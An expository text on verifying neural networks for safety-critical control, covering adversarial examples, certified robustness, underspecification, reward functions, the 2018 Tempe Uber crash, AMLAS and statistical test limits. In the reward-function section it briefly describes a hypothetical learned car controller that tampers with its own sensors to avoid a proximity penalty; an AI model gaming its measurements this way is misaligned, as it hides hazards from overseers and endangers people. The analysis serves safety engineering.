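Averaging helps only if the average is an acceptable answer. If half the drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that averages their steering drives straight into it. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996) proposes a procedure for detecting relations that have more than one correct output for the same input.

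### Training with noise

Sensor readings are also noisy during operation. Developers can prepare a network for this by adding random noise to the inputs during training while leaving the correct outputs unchanged. Bishop worked out what this does. For one input x and a small disturbance ξ,

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ f′(x) + ½ ξ² f″(x)

where f′ is the slope of the network's response and f″ is its curvature. If the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and t is the correct output, the squared error averaged over the noise is approximately

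(f(x) − t)² + σ² f′(x)² + σ² (f(x) − t) f″(x)

Towards the end of training, f(x) is close to the average of t, so the last term roughly cancels out over the examples. With many inputs, the squared slope becomes the squared length of the gradient ∇f, the list of slopes for the individual inputs. Writing E for the average over the examples and the noise gives

E[(f(x + ξ) − t)²] ≈ E[(f(x) − t)²] + σ² E‖∇f(x)‖²

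Training with noise is therefore nearly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on steep responses. If σ is 0.1, a slope of 1 adds 0.01 to the error and a slope of 3 adds 0.09. The approximation holds only for small noise.

A less steep response passes on less sensor noise, but it can also make a controller too weak. Take an unstable plant whose position x grows by a factor of 1.2 every second, and a controller that subtracts k · x. The next position is (1.2 − k) · x, so k has to be above 0.2 for the plant to settle. Suppose an expert's examples use k = 0.3 and the network can learn only a straight line through zero. Training with noise then gives

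k = 0.3 · s² / (s² + σ²)

where s is the standard deviation of the positions in the examples. If σ equals s, the network learns k = 0.15, and the position grows by 5% every second. This could easily happen by accident, because a good operator keeps the plant close to its target, which makes s small.

### Random noise and chosen disturbances

Bishop's penalty is an average, so it says little about the worst disturbance of a given size. For example, take a single linear neuron that receives 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 image, and whose weights are all 0.01. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, most of the noise cancels out, and the output's standard deviation is

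0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01

If every pixel instead changes by 0.01 in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the output moves by

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

Training with the independent noise would hardly discourage this. The squared length of the gradient is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so the penalty is only σ² × 1 = 0.0001.

Independent noise would practically never change the output by 1, since even a one-in-a-billion deviation would move it by only about 0.06. But a slightly longer camera exposure brightens all the pixels together, so this neuron would fail even without an attacker. If half its weights were negative, the effects of uniform brightening would cancel out, but another pattern of equally small changes would still move the output by 1.

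Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that trained networks have this weakness. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and called the altered images adversarial examples. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and misclassified only 1.5% of new handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes found by the search, averaging about 0.065 per pixel, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3%. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network seem very robust.

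About 20% of the adversarial examples made for this network also fooled a smaller one with 100 neurons per layer, which is another reason to doubt that networks voting on an answer err independently. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it is not specific to deep networks. It was still common more than a decade later, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

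The factor of 100 between the two disturbances of the linear neuron is the square root of the number of inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar relation holds for all linear classifiers and for those whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat. If d is the number of inputs, a disturbance in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest deliberately chosen one that changes the answer. For one network that classifies photographs, √d is about 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, reports the same relation for two common types of random noise.

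Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly chosen disturbances. If someone picks the worst disturbance from a random set of m independent directions, the factor falls from √d to √(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. In experiments on four networks, the average disturbance was within about 10% of this prediction. The researchers also changed the classification of a photograph by faintly overlaying words such as "SPAIN".

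Rain on a lens or a low sun changes many pixels together, so it is not independent noise, but it is not a deliberate attack either. The theorem does not predict its effect, because the directions of these changes are not random. However, the partly chosen disturbances show that a network can be vulnerable even when somebody has far less than full control over the pixels.

The difference between random and chosen disturbances matters less for controllers with few inputs. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so if they are scaled alike, the factor is only about 2.2. For the 39 inputs of InnoCube's network, it is about 6. Random noise tests are therefore more informative for these networks than for one that steers by camera, but they still prove nothing about the worst case.

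### Local robustness

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. For a controller with continuous outputs, the corresponding requirement is that the command changes by no more than a stated tolerance. The definition must also specify how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance allows each input to change by up to ε, while the ℓ2 distance limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to ε.

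The verification tools described earlier can prove local robustness around individual inputs, but this is often slow for large networks. A faster method uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the highest class score exceeds the next by M, no disturbance with an ℓ2 length of up to

M / (√2 · L)

can change the answer. With M = 0.5 and L = 1, this radius is about 0.35. An ordinary network's L is unknown, and multiplying the limits for its layers usually gives far too large a number. Ten layers that can each magnify a change by 3 give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can magnify a change at all, and train them to keep the scores well apart.

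Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results for ℓ2 disturbances.

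The share p has to be estimated from a sample of votes, so the guarantee is statistical. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, a system needs about 690 runs that all agree. InnoCube's processor could run its network 26 times a second, so 690 runs would take about 27 seconds. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so it no longer holds if a developer switches back to the original network to save time.

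Neither method shows that the network's answer is right. Brau and colleagues stress that if a network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in the chosen distance measure. If dirt on the lens changes all three colour values of every pixel in a ten-by-ten patch by half the brightness range, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, far beyond the radius of 1.16 above.

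### What robustness costs in accuracy

Researchers also make networks more robust without certificates. In adversarial training, a program searches for a harmful disturbance of each training image and trains the network to classify the disturbed image correctly. The search may miss the worst disturbance, so developers can only measure the result by attacking the finished network. Brau and colleagues note that many defences looked effective until someone tried a better attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit.

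*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified results for Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests adversarially trained models on 1,000 photographs. The table shows some of the stronger results on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

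| Images | Permitted disturbance | Evidence | Accuracy without disturbance | Accuracy with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 length 36/255 | Certificate | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 length 108/255 | Certificate | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Attacks | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 length 36/255 | Certificate | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 length 1 | Certificate | 41.0% | 22.4% |
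| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | Attacks | 75.0% | 53.6% |

The certified disturbances are much smaller than those in the attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, 12 times the certified length of 36/255. On a typical ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a disturbance of length 1 spread evenly would change each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Hu and colleagues can certify a correct answer against disturbances up to that length for only 22.4% of the photographs.

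Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on undisturbed images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 99.5% accurate, while the most robust one is 93.6% accurate. This difference of 5.9 percentage points means that the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on undisturbed images. Part of the difference comes from the models' designs. When Bunzel compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The robust models date from 2024 or earlier.

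Whether the robust network is safer for a safety-critical controller depends on the inputs the controller will receive. If disturbances that fool the ordinary network are rare in operation and nobody can tamper with the sensors, the robust network could cause more accidents because it makes more mistakes on undisturbed images. These figures also count errors on separate images. A controller may recover from an error on one image if the network gets the next one right, but a disturbance such as dirt on the lens affects many images in a row.

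### Far from the training data

A network also gives an output for inputs that resemble nothing in its training data, and it may give that output with great confidence. Take a classifier with one input x that estimates the probability of danger as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 3)))

Suppose all its training inputs lay between 2 and 4. At x = 4, p is 0.88. At x = 10, far outside that range, p is 0.999999. Larger networks can behave in the same way. As an input moves ever further in one direction, the neurons in a ReLU network eventually stop switching on or off. The network's scores then change linearly, and the difference between the highest two usually grows without limit.

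Bishop shows that a classifier's outputs can be read as probabilities, but only if the network is well trained and the inputs resemble its training data. Nabney and colleagues accordingly define extrapolation by the density of the training data. Dense examples constrain the network's behaviour, which is unconstrained and unreliable where examples are sparse. An input can therefore lie between two groups of examples and still require extrapolation.

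Nabney and colleagues found this problem in a medical device that was already in use. Questar, developed by Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, measures a sleeping patient's brain waves and uses a neural network to score wakefulness every second. Its developers tested it on 7,200 samples and under clinical conditions, and its scores matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did. But it tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness, and nothing in the device checked for them. The developers also calculated error bars to show how far each output could be trusted, but these were unreliable on new data.

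Nabney and colleagues do not explain why unfamiliar signals were classified as "awake". One possible reason is that Questar used radial basis function networks, whose hidden neurons respond only to inputs near their own centres. An input far from every centre activates almost none of them, so the output depends mostly on the fixed biases. A false "awake" is a nuisance to a doctor who reads the results afterwards, but the same fault would stop an alarm for drowsy drivers from sounding.

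Bishop had suggested a remedy in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which was to measure how much an input differs from the training data and relate this to the reliability of the output. He demonstrated the method on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines. A simple version estimates the density of the training inputs and raises an alarm when the density at a new input is below a threshold. If the training temperatures averaged 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 45 would be five standard deviations from the mean and would trigger the alarm. Researchers now usually call this out-of-distribution detection.

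A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. Researchers often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report how many unfamiliar ones it misses. In a controller that acts once a second, this setting would cause a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. To cause only one a day, the detector would have to accept all but one in 86,400 familiar inputs, so it would normally miss more unfamiliar ones than the published figure. That figure also covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input the researchers tried.

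Novelty detection does not solve the problem of adversarial examples either. A detector may fail to flag an image that differs from a training image by a few hundredths in each pixel, and the network can still misclassify it.

### No correct answer to compare with

A test oracle is the means by which software testers determine the correct output for a test. For a light curtain, the oracle is the rule that the robot stops when something breaks a beam. Morgan and Austin noted that people turn to networks where solutions are not well defined. Testers are therefore less likely to have an oracle for tasks that depend more on a network's tolerance of imprecision.

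Questar's testers used experts' judgements instead. Such a test can show that the network agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does, but not which of them is right when they disagree. Experts traditionally scored sleep in 30-second intervals, while Questar gives a score every second, so most of its outputs had no human score for comparison.

Nabney and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a planned engine controller. Existing controllers look up the ignition timing and fuel volume in tables, which engineers fill by adjusting a running engine until they are satisfied with it. The tables typically divide each input into 16 bands, so three inputs such as load, speed and temperature give 4,096 combinations, and the engineers measure only some of them. The project aimed to replace straight-line interpolation between the measurements with a network. Where the two differ,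 a tester needs a new measurement to find out which is better. Even then, the answer depends on the weight given to performance, emissions, fuel economy and driveability, and the developers had not ranked their objectives.

Testers without an oracle to supply the correct outputs can still check whether a network's outputs are consistent. For example, mirroring the image should make a steering network turn by the same amount in the opposite direction, provided the traffic rules are symmetrical too. Testers can also check local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input barely change the output. But a network that always steers straight ahead would pass both checks.

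One test is also weak evidence about nearby inputs unless there is a known limit, such as a Lipschitz constant, on how steeply the output can change. Suppose a network's inputs run from 0 to 1, its Lipschitz constant is 2, and a change of 0.1 in the output does not matter. Each test then covers every input within an ℓ2 distance of 0.05. For five inputs, a grid of about 6.4 million tests covers the whole range, which a computer could run in a reasonable time. For 39 inputs, the same method needs about 10⁷⁰ tests. Either way, somebody still has to know the correct output at every grid point.

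## What can be verified when examples replace a specification?

Unlike a light curtain's one-line rule, which covers every input the curtain can receive, a training set covers only the inputs in it. However many examples it contains, infinitely many functions fit them, and these functions can differ on any other input.

Suppose a robot should slow down as a person comes closer, and its developers have three examples: 0.5 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away, 1.0 at 2 metres and 1.5 at 3 metres. The obvious function is half the distance, but every function of this form fits the examples exactly:

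v = d/2 + c · (d − 1)(d − 2)(d − 3)

Here v is the speed, d is the distance, and c can be any number, because the added term is always zero at 1, 2 and 3 metres. When a person is half a metre away, the function with c = 0 gives 0.25 metres per second. The function with c = −0.5 gives about 1.19, so the robot would move faster than when the person was 2 metres away. A fourth example at half a metre would settle the value of c, but the developers could then add a term with four brackets that is zero at all four distances, and its coefficient could again be any number.

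The network's design and the training procedure favour some of these functions, often the smoother ones. A network could not generalise without such preferences, but nobody has stated them as requirements, so a verifier has nothing to check them against.

### Tasks without a complete specification

Some networks can be checked against a target, such as the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks imitate, but no such table exists for a network that recognises pedestrians.

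Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examine how replacing a specification with examples affects compliance with the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. Under ISO 26262, developers identify hazards, set safety goals, and derive increasingly detailed requirements from them, down to individual software units. They then test each level against its specification. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, point out that this process assumes a full specification of each component's behaviour. A training set cannot replace that specification because it is necessarily incomplete. Training only fits the network to the examples as well as the network and the procedure allow, so it does not count as verification either.

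Developers can still state the requirement "identify pedestrians", trace it to the hazard of hitting one, specify the data they need and check that they have collected it. But they lack a complete definition of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suspect that nobody can write one, because there is evidence that rules capture human categories only partly and that examples are also needed. If they are right, the standard can't solve the problem by requiring ordinary code, since a programmer would need the same definition.

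One proposal is that the standard could require conventional programming where developers can fully specify a function, and relax its demand for complete specifications elsewhere. Developers would then write partial specifications, which state some properties of a correct answer. For example, a specification could state that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, so the car could reject the label "pedestrian" for anything taller. This rule is easy to check, but an 8-foot signpost mislabeled as a pedestrian would pass. The rule could also do harm by rejecting a real pedestrian if the network draws its box around both the person and a ladder they are carrying, so even a partial specification needs validation.

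Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units. About 40% of them, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply to learned components at all. They suggest that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead. The purpose of the variable-name rule, for example, is to make the implementation easier to understand. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts each requirement in the software part of the standard to supervised learning and proposes new ones to fill gaps.

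### Equal scores, different networks

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a training process can produce many different networks with equally good held-out scores. They call such a process underspecified.

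One of their examples needs no network. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so we cannot tell the two pairs apart from early case numbers. But under the model's equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and only about 4.5% with the second. Which pair the fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

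To see whether the same happens with real networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They also produced 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, by starting from one pretrained network and varying the random choices in the last stage of training. They tested all the models on ordinary held-out photographs, on photographs with strong artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

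| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the spread is roughly normal, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 percentage points on pixelated images and half a point on ordinary ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that held-out scores correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corrupted images, so picking the copy with the best held-out score would not have helped.

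Low average accuracy is a bigger problem than the spread between copies. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, so most of the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the seed. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar accuracy, but any two of them gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as conservative, since changing the seed produces only a few of the networks that would score equally well.

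They found the same effect in a system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights for the last training stage varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on images from familiar types. For the four familiar types, the probabilities given by two of these versions matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well, but for the new type, one matched much better than the other. The developers of a car could run into this problem if they changed its camera supplier.

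In a safety case, evidence about one trained network does not automatically apply to another produced by the same process. Developers who retrain a network with the same data and settings therefore have to repeat the tests, including those for conditions outside the training data.

### Rewards as specifications

In reinforcement learning, a formula called the reward function scores the controller's results. It looks more like a specification than a set of examples does, because it covers every situation, but it leaves open how the controller should achieve those results.

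In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues used this method on a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. Their network reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The reward function compares quantities such as the plasma's position, current and shape with their targets, converts each difference into a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores. In the first experiment, the typical errors in current and shape were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres, well within the stated aims of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres.

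The researchers kept the reward function short so that training could produce solutions they hadn't specified. When they asked only for a certain plasma position and current, training produced a controller that also made the plasma rounder, which removed a vertical instability. This was a good solution to the task as stated. But taller plasmas hold their heat better, so the same controller would have been wrong for an experiment that needed good confinement, and the reward function would still have given it a high score.

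The researchers also extended the formula as they discovered what it lacked. The power supplies could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction, so they added an objective that discouraged currents near zero. They also penalised states where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. InnoCube's later penalty for spinning too fast was a similar addition.

A reward function is also a weak way to forbid something. Degrave and colleagues end a simulated run and subtract a large number of points if the plasma breaks certain limits. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and applies in one run out of 1,000. This lowers the average score by 0.1 points, so a controller that breaks the limit this often still has a higher average if its riskier behaviour adds 0.2 points to each of the other runs. To verify that a controller stays within a limit, someone has to state the limit separately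 and check the trained network against it.

A controller can even score well by interfering with the measurements used to score it. Salay and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a car that is penalized for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. The car would avoid the penalty while creating the hazard the penalty was meant to prevent.

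### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing between junctions, where there was no pedestrian crossing. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
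|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

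The sensors therefore detected her in time. Braking within the software's limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour could stop in about 42 metres, which it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. But the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. A human operator was supposed to intervene, but she was looking down until about a second before impact, and her phone was streaming a television show.

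The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. Developers usually train networks for this kind of recognition, so the changing labels were probably a fault in a learned part. The other faults that the NTSB describes were design decisions. The software assigned likely goals to the objects it recognised, such as following a lane, but it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a marked crossing. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. Whenever a label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the lidar (a laser scanner) had been detecting her for 1.3 seconds, which might have been enough to show that she was moving across the road, even without a correct label.

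Uber's engineers had added the braking delay because they worried about false alarms. They had also decided that the software should not brake as hard as its limits allowed if this would only reduce the force of a collision. They had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

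After the crash, Uber added crossing the road between junctions as a possible goal, kept an object's history when its label changed, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It also recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, so the simulation does not separate the effect of the new rules from that of better recognition.

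The two kinds of fault need different evidence. A reviewer could have read the rule that deleted an object's history and asked what would happen if the label kept changing. The labels probably had no such rule to read, so someone would have had to anticipate people pushing bicycles at night and test the recognition software for that case.

### Specifying only the hazards

Developers who lack a full specification can still state what must never happen. This works well when a hazard can be described using quantities the controller measures, such as speed and distance. For the robot, they could require a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second whenever a person is less than a metre away. This requirement rules out every function with c below about −0.083, including the one with c = −0.5, without worsening the fit to the three examples. D'Amour and colleagues similarly suggest that adding requirements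 need not reduce held-out accuracy, because many networks score equally well and some may also meet the requirements.

A rule against driving into any solid object would avoid the need to define a pedestrian, but the car would still have to recognize real objects. Sensors sometimes report objects that are not there, and a car that brakes hard for all of them could cause rear-end collisions. The developers therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough to make the car brake, as Uber did with its braking delay.

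The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings, and their training prepared them for it. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company therefore knew about the hazard but had not turned it into an adequate software requirement.

Salay and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as covering only hazards caused by malfunctions. They wanted its definition of a hazard to include harm from how people behave around automation, such as when a driver stops paying attention because the car seems to manage by itself. The Tempe crash illustrates their concern. The software reported no sensor or system failure, and while the car was moving on public roads before the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console.

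### Specifying the data and the process

Developers can also write a specification for the examples themselves. AMLAS, a complete procedure for building a safety case, includes this step. It comes from the University of York, where Morgan and Austin had worked on the same problem 30 years earlier. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure's six stages using a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

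In the first stage, the developers define what the component has to do for the vehicle to be safe. They decide how many missed signs are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, taking into account the car's braking distance and the number of camera frames in which each sign appears. In the example, the network has to detect any stop sign on the planned route in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. False detections have to occur in less than 1% of frames, and the network has to locate real signs to within 1.2 metres.

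A tester can check these numbers, but their meaning depends on how the errors are distributed. A network that misses the same one sign in 20 in every frame can meet the 95% requirement if it applies to all signs together, but not if it applies to each sign separately. A false detection rate of 1% would give 360 false signs an hour from a camera that takes ten frames a second, so the rest of the system has to filter them, for example by waiting for several detections in a row. This removes isolated errors, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause a false detection in every frame.

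The second stage translates the requirements into measures that machine learning developers use. In the example, the mean average precision must be at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false signs and how well the predicted boxes fit. The developers then have to show that a system with this score meets the three original requirements. This is difficult because box overlap is measured in the picture, while the requirement is in metres. A sideways error of the same number of pixels is eight times as large in metres at a distance of 80 metres as at 10. Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold rarely captures safe performance in practice.

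The network also has to keep this score throughout its operating domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. That gives 1,728 combinations, so 100 images of each would require 172,800 images. Their illustrative list omits falling snow, and checking the data against the list would not reveal the omission. They say researchers are still working on how to show that such a description is complete.

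In the third stage, the developers set requirements for the data, which must be relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Balanced data include enough of the cases that matter for safety, which are often rare. The developers keep separate sets for training, for their own tests and for final verification, and record how they obtained them. The fourth stage covers training. In the fifth, the developers verify the network on inputs that were not in the training data, and in the sixth, they examine whether it still meets the safety requirements as part of the whole vehicle. Each stage adds claims, assumptions and evidence to the safety case. If the developers find a problem at a later stage, they return to an earlier one.

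AMLAS makes it much easier to see where an argument is weak, which I think is its main value, but it does not supply the missing specification. A verifier can check that the data meet their requirements, but the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on identical data and still behaved differently on corrupted images. The verifier must therefore also test the finished network, and how many tests are enough is a statistical question.

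The method also assumes that an earlier analysis correctly identified the component's safety requirements. If that analysis overlooked people crossing away from marked crossings, the developers could complete all six stages without noticing the omission. In Uber's case, the first or last stage might have revealed that the path prediction relied on stable labels, because both examine the component's role in the vehicle. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, so controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as those for InnoCube and the tokamak, fall outside its main focus.

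### Conventional specifications have gaps too

A defender of neural networks can reply that ordinary software does not have complete specifications either. Uber's rules for predicting a pedestrian's path and its policy for emergency braking were both incomplete. One of the ten properties for ACAS Xu turned out to require something unnecessary. Aviation rules make applicants validate their requirements because these are often wrong or missing. Regulators who rejected every system with an incomplete specification would also have to reject much conventional software.

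This is a good argument against demanding a perfect specification only for networks, but the two cases still differ. A reviewer can read how code will handle a situation the programmer overlooked, whereas nobody can look up in advance how a network will respond to a situation missing from its training set. That response depends on the random seed, among other things. Readable code gives reviewers a chance to find the gap, though they may still miss it, as the 50,000 earlier trips in Tempe show.

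The difference also affects repairs. Uber could add a goal for pedestrians without changing its other rules. To correct a network's response to people with bicycles, developers would normally add examples and retrain it, which can change its responses to everything else. Salay and colleagues say this is one reason developers may be unable to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

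## How much testing would show a network safe enough?

Developers who retrain a network to correct a fault have to test it again, and somebody has to decide how many tests are enough. Statistics gives a definite answer if the tests are a random sample of the situations the network will meet.

### Three divided by p

Suppose a network fails dangerously with probability p in each test, whatever happened in the other tests. The probability that n tests show no failure is

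(1 − p)^n

If p were 1%, 300 tests would all succeed only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 successes can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. In general, the claim needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p tests in total to support the same claim, and with two failures about 6.3/p. The confidence figure describes the test, not the network. A network that fails with probability p or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

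For a controller that runs continuously, hours of operation take the place of tests. Showing that it meets aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour requires about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one system. With a thousand systems running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

This limit applies to all software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight control system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take 114 years with 10,000 copies on test, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Voting among separately written versions does not help, because testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh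 Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. Adding evidence of good engineering practice to the test results supported stronger claims, but these were often still several orders of magnitude too weak.

The limit is less severe for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

R · K · t / P

where R is the time one test takes, K is the number of inputs per hour, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. With ten inputs a second and a tenth of a second per test, their flight control system needs 1.14 million years. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years, if each test still took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one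 meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### What is different about networks

In some respects, networks are easier to test than other software. A layered network without memory gives the same output for the same input whatever it processed before, while a conventional program can corrupt its stored data and fail much later. Small networks are also fast to test. Three billion hours at one command per second come to about 10¹³ commands, which a graphics processor could calculate in under two weeks at ten million per second.

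But someone would have to supply 10¹³ realistic inputs and judge the outputs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and say that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the test oracle can be trusted, and many tasks that suit networks have no oracle.

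No manufacturer tests flight software for three billion hours before certification, so regulators rely on evidence about how it was developed. This approach is harder to apply to a trained network than to ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini found it unconvincing even for ordinary software. They paraphrased the aviation standard of the time as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, substituting another method that was insufficient.

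### When a clean record misleads

The 3/p rule also assumes that the tests match real use. Suppose a network that detects pedestrians fails in 1% of encounters at night and never by day. Testers try 3,000 encounters, only 30 of them at night. They have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, in which case they would claim that the network fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If half the encounters in real use are at night, the network will fail in 1 in 200.

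The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, but they may all show the same street, in the same light, with the same three people. Counting each image as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence. Encounters with different people on different days are closer to the independent trials the formula requires.

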